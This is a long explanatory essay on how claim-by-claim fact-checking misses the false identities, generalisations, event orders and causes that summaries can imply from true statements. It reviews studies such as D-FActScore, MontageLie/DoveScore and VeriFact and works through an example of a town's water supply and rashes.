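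*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages on two men with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man in American football who died in 1970. A language model wrote one biography that contained both dates, so its readers will believe that the swimmer died in his thirties. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography if the checker may use either page.

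To see how easily this happens, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a set of 500 ambiguous names picked at random from the Wikipedia pages that list people or things with the same name. Each name belonged to 4.6 Wikipedia subjects on average. For each name, a search program fetched five short passages from Wikipedia, and a language model had to write a biography from these passages alone, with citations. The models could have told the people apart, because each passage came with its page title, which often included a label such as "(swimmer)".

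Chiang and Lee first scored the biographies with FActScore, a widely used form of claim-by-claim checking that accepts a claim if any Wikipedia page supports it. It therefore can't register that two supported claims concern different people. Their corrected version, D-FActScore, works in four steps:

1. Split the biography into atomic claims.
2. Put claims in the same group if someone with no other knowledge would take them to be about the same person.
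3. For each group, find the Wikipedia page that supports the largest share of its claims.
4. Count a claim as supported only if the page chosen for its group supports it.

If the groups are *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, and *e*ᵢ is the page chosen for group *A*ᵢ, then

D-FActScore = (claims in *A*₁ that *e*₁ supports + claims in *A*₂ that *e*₂ supports + …) / all atomic claims.

One of the biographies describes three men named John Hemming as if they were one. It attributes the second man's grammar school and the third man's physics degree to the first, a historian and explorer born in 1935. Its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim. D-FActScore puts all the claims in a single group because a reader would take them to be about one man. The page that best matches the group supports 71% of the claims, so the D-FActScore is 71%.

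A biography can include several people without misleading anyone if it keeps them apart. Another model's paragraph about Joseph F. Smith first describes a president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, who was born in 1838, and then an American politician born in 1920. Readers can see that these are two men, so the claims form two groups. Both scores are 87%.

Three freelance fact-checkers scored 100 biographies from each of three models. For each biography, they also counted how many people with the subject's name a reader would think it described, and how many its information actually came from.

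| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 (13B) | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The new score reversed the order of the two weaker models. Llama had looked more accurate than Tulu because it was good at copying sentences from the passages, and copied sentences tend to pass a claim-by-claim check. But Llama almost always wrote as if there were only one person, while Tulu copied less and was better at keeping people apart. As with the extractive summaries, staying close to the source's wording didn't prevent false combinations.

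Chiang and Lee then automated the scoring and ran it on all 500 names and five models. The automatic version gave higher scores than the fact-checkers, with Llama getting 86.4% instead of 78.4% on the same biographies, but it ranked the three models in the same order. A version of Llama more than five times as large, with 70 billion parameters, scored less than one percentage point higher in the main test. Showing the models sample biographies of people with ambiguous names made no consistent difference.

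These results come from old models and deliberately ambiguous names, so they don't show how often a current summariser confuses people in ordinary use. Checking is also easier on Wikipedia because each person has a separate page. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which pages describe the same person, for example by matching a doctoral student's professional profile with a list of papers.

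D-FActScore detects only false identities. Chiang and Lee illustrate this limit with an invented sentence in which Tokyo has some 14 million people because no Japanese mountain is higher than Fuji. Both facts are true, but one doesn't cause the other. They didn't evaluate such relations and knew of no earlier work that had. The Alder summary would also pass a version of their test that grouped claims by town, because its claims about Alder all concern the same Alder and its claims about Birch and Cedar concern the right towns. Few people would believe that a mountain's height determines a city's population, but readers can easily believe that new water causes rashes.

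### General claims that a summary states

A summary can make something seem more widespread than it is by stating a general claim, such as "Rashes are rising across the region", or by naming two towns, Birch and Cedar, and leaving the reader to generalise. A checker can compare the general claim with the survey of 30 towns and see that it goes too far, but will find nothing wrong with the statements about the two towns. Most research on generated summaries concerns stated claims.

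The largest study is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific abstracts and articles that the models had summarised, and looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- dropping a limit on who or what it covers, so that a finding about certain patients becomes one about patients in general
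- changing the past tense to the present, so that what happened in a study becomes what happens
- turning a finding into a recommendation

In one abstract, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients, leaving out the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

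Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a general conclusion of one of these kinds. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with Llama 3.3. With Claude models, the number didn't differ significantly from that of the abstracts. For full-length articles, the researchers also compared some of the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a general conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

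Overall, telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a general conclusion compared with a plain request, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced fewer general conclusions when told this. Setting a model to give its most predictable output reduced the odds by about three-quarters.

Peters and Chin-Yee applied a strict standard, counting even a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a broader claim. They used the original's wording as the baseline without asking whether the evidence justified a broader claim, so some of the changes they counted may have been harmless. But readers do respond to such differences. In a later study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two chatbots to rate how widely scientific conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. Each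 conclusion appeared as a bare statement, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", in the past tense, or with a "might" or "suggests". The bare statements received ratings about a third of a point higher than the other two forms.

Linguists call bare statements of this kind generics. They fall between stated and implied general claims because they don't specify whether they cover some, most or all cases. Peters and colleagues found that readers differ in how broadly they interpret generics. Laypeople's ratings were about 0.3 points higher than psychologists' and about 0.5 points higher than biomedical researchers'. A scientist who checks a summary may therefore accept a generic that a member of the public will understand too broadly. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings than laypeople, which may help explain why language models write so many generics.

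Newer models also tend to exaggerate how certain a finding is. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the rewrites expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. One radiology report listed a lung disease among several possible explanations for an X-ray finding, but the paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease. This causal link is false or unsupported, but it is written out, so a checker can see it by comparing the two sentences.

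Tests for generated text also tend to define overgeneralisation as dropping the limits on a claim. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of detecting false statements by language models, uses texts full of narrow claims, such as a 12% rise in the use of digital advisory tools among retail clients in one region during one quarter. The expected error is a summary that reports the rise without those limits. A summary that kept every limit but listed only the regions with a rise would pass, even though it could suggest that use rose generally.

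### Patterns that readers infer from a few cases

Experiments on news reports are the best available guide to what readers make of such a list. *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996) used several versions of a report about the minority of American family farmers who were in trouble. One version told only the stories of failing farms, another included failing and successful farms in their true proportions, and a third fell in between. All of them also gave general information about the problem, some more precisely than others.

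People who had read only about failing farms gave the least accurate estimates of how many were failing, and those who had read about a representative selection gave the most accurate. This difference remained despite the general information in the report, and was still there one or two weeks later. If the same holds for generated summaries, telling readers that only 2 of 30 towns saw a rise would help less when the summary describes just those two.

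According to *The Engaging Effect of Exemplars*, research has consistently shown that individual cases outweigh general figures when people who follow the news judge the extent of a problem or trend. "Consistently" may be too strong, because the effect looks less robust in analyses that account for several measurements coming from the same study. Bigsby and Bigman combined 26 studies with 5,480 participants and found that messages with individual cases persuaded people more than messages with general figures or no cases. Their finding concerns persuasion, which is different from misjudging how common something is.

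In experiments about an imaginary city, *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* found that people judged a behaviour to be more common when more individuals had engaged in it, and that the number of individuals mattered more than how often the behaviour had occurred. Reports from two towns might therefore suggest a trend more strongly than two reports from one town. Peter and Zerback (2017), in *The role of similarity in exemplification effects*, argue that people should generalise more readily from cases that resemble the wider population. The Alder summary does not mark Birch and Cedar as unusual, so readers have little reason to think that other nearby towns are different.

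Hardly anyone has measured the same effect in generated summaries. In the news experiments, researchers chose the cases deliberately and participants read conventional reports. We don't know how often language models list unrepresentative cases without comment, or how many readers then infer a pattern. The rates that Peters and Chin-Yee found don't answer either question, because they count general claims, and a sentence about two named towns doesn't contain one.

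How much two cases reveal about a pattern depends on how the writer chose them. Suppose a writer picks two of the 30 towns at random. If only 2 towns had a rise in rashes, the chance of picking both is 1 in 435. If 20 had a rise, the chance that both chosen towns did is 190 in 435, or 44%. Two rises in a random pair would therefore be strong evidence of a widespread problem. But a program that searches for towns with more rashes will find two either way, so its reader can safely conclude only that at least two towns had a rise.

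## True events told in a misleading order

A summary can also create a false link while keeping every event, simply by telling the events in a different order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give an example with three events:

- In the true order, Mike hit Amy. Mike and Amy broke up. Amy went to the movies with John.
- In the changed order, Amy went to the movies with John. Mike hit Amy. Mike and Amy broke up.

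The true order suggests that Mike's violence ended the relationship and that Amy started seeing someone else afterwards. The changed order suggests that Mike hit Amy because she had gone out with another man, which shifts some of the blame onto her. Both versions use the same three true sentences, but readers normally assume that events happened in the order they are told. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that language models did the same. After reading true posts about the Charlie Hebdo attack, the models concluded that a police officer was the first to die, because he appeared early in the account.

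Checking each claim separately can't distinguish the two versions, because both break down into the same individual claims. Zheng and colleagues built a test of how well existing checkers detect changes in order. They also built a new checker that takes order into account.

### Building the MontageLie test

The test is called MontageLie, after the film technique of giving scenes a new meaning by rearranging them. It starts from 1,303 source texts with summaries. The sources are 666 transcripts of television episodes and 637 literary texts. They average about 4,200 words, and the summaries about 260.

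GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, listed the events of each summary in chronological order. A program then shuffled each list to four set degrees, and the model retold the events in each new order. The model received the events one at a time because models given the whole shuffled list often failed to follow its order. Each accurate summary therefore has four misleading versions. The model also rephrased all five texts using a different narrative technique, such as turning a chronological account into a flashback.

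Two people, one of them from the research team, checked the misleading versions of 50 summaries. At every degree of shuffling, they judged that at least 96% of the texts differed in meaning from the original, at least 98% kept the same events, and at least 94% read smoothly. They didn't record which false causes, if any, a reader would infer. Reversing two unrelated events, for example, changes a text's meaning but may not lead anyone to blame the wrong person.

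### Measuring how far events are out of order

Zheng and colleagues measure a shuffle by the share of pairs of events that it puts in the wrong order. A list of *n* events contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so

shuffle degree = pairs in the wrong order / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

The shuffle degree is 0 for the original order and 1 for a complete reversal. If a text tells four events in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, only one of the six pairs, events 2 and 3, is in the wrong order. The shuffle degree is 1/6, and the order score, which is 1 minus the shuffle degree, is 5/6. In the changed story about Amy, the outing wrongly comes before both the blow and the break-up, so two of the three pairs are wrong and the order score is 1/3.

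The four levels of MontageLie cover separate ranges of this measure. Their names describe how hard the change should be to detect.

| Level | Pairs in the wrong order | In a summary with 10 events (45 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% to 90% | 36 to 40 |
| Medium | 55% to 65% | 25 to 29 |
| Hard | 30% to 40% | 14 to 18 |
| Extreme | 5% to 15% | 3 to 6 |

The measure treats all pairs alike, regardless of what readers infer from their order. If a text swaps the last two events of the true story, Amy seems to have gone out with John while she was still with Mike. If it swaps the first two instead, Mike seems to have hit her after they separated. Each text has one wrong pair out of three and an order score of 2/3, although only the first casts suspicion on Amy. Swapping two errands that Amy ran on the same afternoon would lower the score just as much.

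### How existing checkers did

Zheng and colleagues report their results as AUC-ROC, the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen accurate summary higher than a randomly chosen misleading one, with ties counting as half. A checker that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

| Checker | What it judges | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Each atomic claim | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
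| AlignScore | Each sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | Each claim, and the order of events | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore, the claim-by-claim method that also failed to detect merged biographies, did no better than chance. The best existing checker was GPT-4o-mini, given the source and the whole summary together and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Larger models tended to judge better. Among the open Qwen3 models, the average rose from 50.90 with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.49 with 32 billion.

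The result may understate what these judges could detect. Their instructions covered factual errors and statements that the source didn't support, but not the order of events. A judge could have noticed that the outing came too early and still given full marks, because every statement was true. With only five possible marks, there were also probably many ties, which pull the result towards 50%.

However, some of the success may have nothing to do with order. ROUGE-1, which counts the words two texts share, regardless of word order, averaged 53.96. It should have scored 50 if order were the only difference between the accurate and misleading texts. People wrote the original summaries and GPT-4o-mini wrote the misleading ones, so a checker could gain a few points by responding to differences in wording. The same differences may explain AlignScore's 56.63, although a sentence that mentions two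 events can also reveal something about their order.

### DoveScore

DoveScore, the researchers' own checker, extends claim-by-claim checking with a comparison of two timelines:

1. A model splits the summary into event claims, such as "Mike hit Amy", and descriptive claims, such as "Amy is a beautiful girl", which don't belong to a particular moment.
2. The model checks each claim against the source.
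3. It puts the supported events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the summary.
4. A program compares the two lists and calculates the order score.

Let *E* be the share of event claims that the source supports, *D* the share of descriptive claims that it supports, *O* the order score, and α the share of all claims that are event claims. Then

DoveScore = α × *E* × *O* + (1 − α) × *D*.

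If the changed story about Amy also describes her as beautiful, it contains three event claims and one descriptive claim, all supported. With an order score of 1/3, the story scores 3/4 × 1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. Checking the four claims separately would give 100%.

The formula can give a misleading text a high score if the text contains a lot of description. If the same story included nine true descriptive claims instead of one, α would fall to 1/4 and the score would rise to 5/6, even though the reader would still blame Amy. The order score by itself is better for finding misleading orders.

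DoveScore beat FActScore by almost 15 points with the same underlying model, so comparing timelines helps. But it beat the whole-text judge by only one point on average, and on the subtlest shuffles it scored 57.87 to the judge's 58.57. The largest Qwen3 model scored slightly higher than both on those shuffles, at 59.24.

DoveScore's event-ordering step is a likely weak point. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, a later and larger OpenAI model, on lists of historical events. The model reliably ordered two events but got lists of five exactly right only about half the time. It almost never ordered longer lists perfectly, and was typically a few swaps off. An extreme-level shuffle of a ten-event summary also differs from the accurate order by only a few swaps, and DoveScore orders the events twice, so it has two chances to make such mistakes. Ordering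 historical events is a different task from reading a story, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Zheng and colleagues call this step critical and underexplored. They had the model sort the whole list at once because comparing events two at a time takes more computation, up to 45 comparisons per text for ten events. The extra computation might be worthwhile, given GPT-4.1's success with pairs.

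### Did the texts only imply a false order?

Zheng and colleagues intended the misleading texts to contain only true statements, but their method may have introduced false ones. At each step, they told GPT-4o-mini that the new event "occurred after the events described above". They told it not to add phrases such as "next", but allowed small changes of wording to make the paragraph flow. If the model wrote "Mike hit Amy after she went to the movies with John", the text would state the false order rather than imply it. The people who reviewed the sample looked for awkward transitions and too many conjunctions, but not specifically for statements of order.

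The rephrased versions of the misleading texts carry a greater risk. A flashback has to make clear that it goes back in time, so one based on the changed story might begin with the break-up and falsely add that Amy had gone out with John before Mike hit her.

If many of the texts state a false order, the whole-text judges did even worse than they appear to have, because they missed plain errors. The results would also be weaker evidence about implied links. Either way, FActScore's result is easy to explain, because splitting a sentence into atomic claims can discard words such as "after".

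The results also don't show how often ordinary summaries tell events in a misleading order, because the researchers shuffled the events on purpose. A summariser would be unlikely to reverse more than 80% of the pairs in a story. Accidental changes would probably look more like the extreme level, where DoveScore and the whole-text judge did worst.

### Later models

The language-model checkers in the MontageLie study all used small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models are better at judging summaries overall but still have difficulty with the order of events.

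*LongNovel* (2026) tested models on 600 summaries of Chinese and English fiction, half of which contained errors. The source texts ranged from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Some of the errors arose when models wrote the summaries. Other models inserted the rest, which were of eight types, including wrong numbers, false causes and events in the wrong order.

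GPT-5.2-chat's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on sound and faulty summaries, was between 74% and 81%, depending on the length of the source. The researchers also read its explanations to see whether it had found the actual errors. It identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. Errors of order and cause tended to be the hardest for all the models. A summary could contain several errors, so a judge could correctly reject it because of a wrong number without noticing that two events had been swapped.

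These percentages aren't comparable with the AUC-ROC figures for MontageLie, and the texts were much longer. A judge can also catch a wrong number by checking one passage of a novel, but may have to compare events that are chapters apart to catch an error of order. Still, the gap between the two types of error suggests that getting better at judging summaries in general doesn't bring an equal improvement in judging order.

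### Honest flashbacks

A checker that looked only at the order in which a summary mentions events would penalise accurate texts. For example, "Amy went to the movies with John. Before that, Mike had hit her and they had broken up" would get an order score of 1/3, the same as the misleading version, because both mention the outing first. But this text states the true order, so no reader would think that the outing provoked the violence.

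DoveScore is designed to avoid this mistake. Its prompt tells the model to put events in chronological order and includes an example with a flashback. In the example, Sarah goes out for lunch and calls a friend, and the text then mentions a message she had replied to "earlier in the morning". The correct answer puts the message before lunch. An honest flashback should therefore get a full order score if the model interprets it correctly.

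Models from 2026 still have trouble with this. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 stories for *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave five models each story with a list of its events and asked how every pair of events related in time. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was right about 91% to 92% of the time on the before-and-after pairs it answered when the story, the list or both put the earlier event first. When both put the later event first, its accuracy fell to 74%, and GPT-6-Luna's was 71%.

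When three of the models wrongly ordered events told in reverse, they followed the order of telling about three-quarters of the time. A model that makes this error while sorting a summary would mistake an honest flashback for a misleading order. The list of events matters too, since DoveScore also gives its model a list to sort. None of the five models was among the strongest of late 2026, which may do better.

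The rephrased texts in MontageLie offer a partial test of whether checkers penalise flashbacks. Zheng and colleagues found that existing checkers gave very similar scores to the original summaries and to accurate rephrasings that told the events differently. They took this as a sign of robustness, but a checker that ignores order, as FActScore does, would also give a summary and its flashback version the same score. A test of whether a checker handles flashbacks correctly would have to show that it accepts accurate ones and rejects misleading texts that mention the events in the same sequence.

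Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap*, built a test closer to this. Their collection, ChronoFake, contains 30,706 generated articles about real events described in Wikipedia. Of these, 9,925 misrepresent the order of events, 10,390 tell events in their true order, and 10,391 use flashbacks but make the true order clear. Wang and colleagues label each article by the order it expresses, so the flashback articles count as true.

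One of the false articles is about the post office in Ebor, which opened in 1868, closed in 1869 and reopened in 1910. The article places the 1868 opening after the other two events. A checker that looks up each event separately can confirm all three. The researchers' system, DelSA, works out the order the article expresses, finds dated evidence for each event, and compares that order with the dates. It classified 89.2% of articles correctly, compared with 81.9% for the best competing method.

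That competitor, DRES, used only the article's text and had no evidence about when events had happened. Its success suggests that many false articles contain other clues, such as awkward wording or an impossible sequence in which an office reopens before it first opens. DelSA may have learned to use such clues too. When Wang and colleagues trained it only on two other collections of news, its accuracy on ChronoFake fell to 69.7%. About 68% of the articles are true, so a program that called every article true would have done almost as well. The researchers also don't report separate results for flashbacks, so it is unclear how many honest ones DelSA wrongly rejected.

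### Order and cause in the Alder summary

Comparing timelines works best when events happen at distinct moments. In Alder, the rise in rashes started before the change of water supplier and continued after it. A checker that dates the rise by its beginning will find that the summary suggests the wrong order, but one that dates it by the 40 cases counted in March will put the change of supplier first and find nothing wrong. DoveScore cannot record that one event overlaps another.

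A checker could ask for the beginning and end of each event instead. Sakhawat and colleagues did this, using a standard set of 13 possible relations between two periods. The models almost never identified partial overlaps correctly, but the evidence is limited because these made up only 2.5% of the pairs.

Even a perfect comparison of the two timelines would establish only the order of events. Neither timeline includes the clinic's explanation that caterpillars caused the rashes, because that is a statement about cause.

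## Why checking each claim and its citation misses false links

Checking each claim separately misses a false cause, pattern or order because no single claim states it. Even a checker that judged every claim correctly and always found the right passage would pass the Alder summary.

### The argument in logic

Let *S* be everything the cited sources say, let *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ be the atomic claims in a summary, and let *r* be a conclusion that readers draw from it. "*S* ⊨ *a*" means that *a* follows from *S*, so that *a* is true whenever everything in *S* is true. When a perfect checker passes the summary, it establishes that

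*S* ⊨ *a*₁, *S* ⊨ *a*₂, …, *S* ⊨ *a*ₙ.

It follows that

*S* ⊨ (*a*₁ and *a*₂ and … and *a*ₙ).

Sources that support every claim also support the claims taken together and anything that follows from them. An implied link *r* doesn't follow from them, because the claims can all be true while *r* is false. Checking each claim against its citation therefore doesn't show whether the sources support *r*, contradict it or have no bearing on it.

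In Alder, all three sentences and the six atomic claims they contain pass, but the sources support none of the three implied links. In a hypothetical second Alder, the clinic still counted 20 cases in January and 40 in March, but the rise in rashes began on 10 March, the clinic traced it to the new water, and 25 of the 30 towns reported more rashes. The same summary would be true of this town, and all three links would hold. It would split into the same claims and score 100% again. Any score calculated only from the claims and the verdicts on them must be the same for both towns, so it can't show whether the implied links are supported.

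Even when each claim is supported, the claims may not be supported together. A name may mean different things in different claims. In the merged biographies that Chiang and Lee studied, each claim is true of some John Hemming, but no one John Hemming fits them all. Support can also be partial. If the sources made each of Alder's six claims only 95% probable, the probability that all six were true could be as low as 70%. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) avoids this difficulty by assuming that nobody could dispute whether a source supports a claim.

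### Where the links disappear

An implied link can disappear at nearly every stage of checking. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) divides a checker's work into four stages. A language model splits the text into claims and rewrites each one to stand alone. The system then retrieves source passages for each claim and evaluates the claim against them. Checkers usually average the verdicts.

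Splitting a text into claims discards the position of each sentence. Shuffling the claims doesn't change the score, so FActScore did no better than chance on reordered stories. Some recent methods try to keep the relations a sentence expresses. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model list any relations of cause, time or comparison in a sentence before splitting it. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) includes a step that restores omitted relations of these kinds.

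Such steps should preserve the causal claim in a sentence like "Rashes have doubled because the town switched its water supplier". The first prompt would miss the link in the Alder summary because it looks at one sentence at a time and the link lies between two. A model following the second procedure might add the cause anyway, but the procedure doesn't tell it to consider what readers would infer.

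Rewriting lets a checker understand a claim without the sentence before it, for example by changing "Its clinic" to "Alder's clinic". But readers infer the link only because the sentences are next to each other. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes a method that comes close to testing for such links. When a sentence is ambiguous, such as "They will update the policy next year", a model judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on its meaning. If they would, the model writes out that meaning, and otherwise it drops the sentence. Most readers would probably also agree that the Alder summary blames the water, but the method applies this test only to unclear references and ambiguous grammar.

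*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines more formally what a sentence means in context. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it answers "he was 25 years old". The paper's test replaces the answer with its explicature, a paraphrase that can stand alone and is true under the same conditions: "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The answer passes if a hearer would accept this paraphrase with "According to the source" in front of it.

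Here the context does supply a relation in time, because the question asked about one. Wilson and Sperber, the relevance theorists who introduced the term "explicature", might also include a cause in the explicature of "Alder switched its water supplier and skin rashes have doubled", while Grice would not. But in the actual summary, the switch and the rashes are in separate sentences, and the definition covers one sentence at a time. Rashkin and colleagues thought that extending it to several would be "relatively straightforward", but did not do so.

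Retrieval then matches each claim with its own source. To discover that the implied order is false, a checker would have to compare the date of the switch in source A with the start of the rise in source B, but no citation points to both. For the other two links, the checker has the relevant evidence. Source B contains the clinic's explanation about caterpillars, and source C shows that 28 towns had no rise. The checker still misses these false links because it only has to decide whether B supports the doubling and whether C reports a rise in Birch and Cedar.

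Pooling the sources wouldn't be enough to catch a false link. One version of FactReasoner compares every claim with every retrieved passage, and another also compares the passages with each other, which helps when sources conflict. Neither compares one claim with another. Even if they did, the system's labels only record whether one statement entails, contradicts, is equivalent to or is unrelated to another. A change of water supplier neither entails nor contradicts a rise in rashes, so "unrelated" would be the correct label, but the reader would still infer that the water caused the rashes.

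The last stage, averaging, leaves unstated links out of both the supported claims and the total. It also gives every claim equal weight, another assumption that Min and colleagues make explicit. If someone wrote out Alder's three links and added them to the six claims, the score would fall to 6/9, or 67%. In a longer text with 97 supported claims, the same three links would lower the score only to 97%, even if they were what readers remembered and acted on.

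### How many links go unchecked

Ten sentences make 9 neighbouring pairs and 45 pairs in all, but pairs don't all carry the same number of links. The first two sentences about Alder carry two links, order and cause, while most sentences that are far apart carry none. In the Penn Discourse Treebank, annotators could supply a suitable connective for nearly three-quarters of the neighbouring pairs that had no connective. At that rate, roughly six or seven of the nine pairs would carry a link, although many of these links would be harmless, such as when the second sentence gives an example of the first.

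Small error rates add up over several links. As an illustration, suppose each of the nine neighbouring pairs carries one link, and each link has an independent 97% chance of being right. The probability that all nine are right is 0.97⁹, or about 76%, so roughly one summary in four would contain at least one false link. At 99% per link, about 9% of summaries would.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A reader who already blames the water will probably interpret the next few sentences with that belief in mind. For the same average error rate, fewer summaries would then contain false links, but those that did would contain more of them.

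### VeriFact's count of lost relations

In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much context and how many relations are lost when software splits a text into claims. They randomly chose 14 real user prompts and collected answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B, two small models from 2024. They split the answers into 451 claims with SAFE, an existing checker that also rewrites claims to stand alone. Four people with experience in fact-checking research examined every claim.

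The annotators judged 57 of the claims (12.68%) to be incomplete, meaning that they needed more context to keep their original meaning. Of these, 51% had lost a condition. For example, one answer predicted what would happen to the price of gold if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the claim that the price could drop by 20% to 50% or more, without that condition. Another 38% of the incomplete claims were ambiguous, and 6% made a comparison without saying what the comparison was with.

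The annotators also looked for relations that appeared in an answer but in none of the extracted claims. They counted only relations of time and of "contingency", a category that includes causes and conditions. On average, an answer had 24.5 extracted claims and 1.24 missing relations, or about one missing relation for every 20 claims. In the answer about gold, the word "making" signalled a causal relation that no claim captured.

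To find missing relations, a program matched each claim with the longest stretch of the answer that the claim repeated, then listed the parts of the answer that no claim had matched. The annotators checked whether these parts signalled a relation, as "afterward" or "due to" would. This is a sensible way to find a "because" that the splitter dropped, but it can't find a relation that no word expresses. In the Alder summary, the unmatched parts might include the "too" in "report more rashes too", which signals neither time nor cause, so the annotators would count no missing relations.

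The figure of 1.24 therefore doesn't measure implied links, and for stated relations it comes from a small sample of answers by two weak models. Cohen's kappa (0 means chance agreement, 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.73 for incomplete claims and 0.69 for missing relations. These figures overstate the agreement between annotators because Liu and colleagues compared each annotator with the merged result, which already included that annotator's own judgments.

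Missing context affected the verdicts. Dropping the "if" from the prediction about gold, for example, changes the claim being checked. In a second study, the annotators worked through 1,168 claims from answers chosen because they contained many of these faults, and completed the incomplete ones. When the researchers rechecked the claims, 24.9% of those the annotators had completed received a different verdict. The number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted claims rose, so the incomplete versions had made the answers look more accurate than they were.

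Splitting text into larger pieces loses fewer relations. In the same paper's comparison of splitting methods, one that extracted fewer, longer claims missed 0.51 relations per answer, while SAFE missed 1.22. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) goes further and checks simple sentences whole. For a complicated sentence, it maps which people and things the wording explicitly connects, checks those connections, and rewrites only the uncertain parts as new claims. The verifier always has the full sentence, including any "because" or "after". But it still judges one sentence at a time, and each sentence about Alder would pass. VeriFact writes an extra claim for each relation it finds missing, but that too depends on a leftover word.

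### Logically sound but misleading

Some fact-checking systems use stricter standards. They translate statements into formal logic and accept a claim only if it follows from premises that they have already verified. Chan and colleagues argue that these systems, too, let misleading statements through, because people infer things that logic doesn't license. Suppose a system has verified only that tariffs for France will go up 10%. Both of these statements follow:

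- "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%." In logic, "*A* or *B*" is true whenever *A* is true. People who hear "or" usually take both possibilities to be open, so they conclude that tariffs for other countries may rise too. The premise gives them no reason to think so.
- "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%." In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its second part is true. People infer that a cut in interest rates would prevent the tariff rise, although the premise has nothing to do with interest rates.

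The second statement creates a link between two unrelated things, as the Alder summary does. The Alder summary relies on an even simpler rule of logic, that anyone who has established *A* and *B* may assert "*A* and *B*". The same rule is enough for the sentence about John's fight with Marilyn and his decision to leave her. A checker could reject the rules behind the tariff examples, but it could hardly forbid joining two true statements.

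Chan and colleagues argue that requiring a statement to pass a second test as well as the logical one would exclude reasonable conclusions. For example, someone who reads that the US central bank may raise interest rates by half a point will sensibly infer that it may also not do so, although this doesn't follow logically. Accepting a statement that passes either test would be no better, since misleading statements can already pass the logical one. This dilemma is less serious if one test applies to what a text states and the other to what readers infer from it. The researchers' own proposal, claim expansion, starts from that distinction.

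Another suggestion is to show people the derivation and let them decide. Chan and his co-authors doubt that many people would inspect it or notice the problem if they did. For the Alder summary, the derivation would be little more than three sentences and their sources, which the citations already show.

The argument shows that a sound checker can approve misleading statements, not that this happens often. The tariff sentences are invented, and a summariser with only the premise about France would have little reason to write either. The researchers point to "or" statements in news reports and a central bank's press conference, but they didn't measure how often existing systems accept misleading ones.

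Researchers who favour formal methods accept that proving a statement sound does not show that it isn't misleading. In *SoK*, Kekatos and colleagues review 121 works relevant to formal methods for fact-checking and call this "a real boundary" on what such methods can deliver. They write that soundness is a property of what a statement means, while being misleading depends on what people take from it. They found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth, let alone its implicatures. They also found no way to combine guarantees about separate parts of a checking system into a guarantee about its published verdict.

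The survey's examples of manipulation have the same structure as the Alder summary. They include a real quotation without the sentence that qualified it, a real statistic attached to the wrong population, and a real photograph from another event. Each item is unaltered, and the falsehood lies in its relation to the claim or the context.

Kekatos and colleagues think the objection applies less to arithmetic. VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against filed data, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. A system of this kind could confirm that 40 cases are twice 20, but that wouldn't show what caused the increase.

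### What claim checking is for

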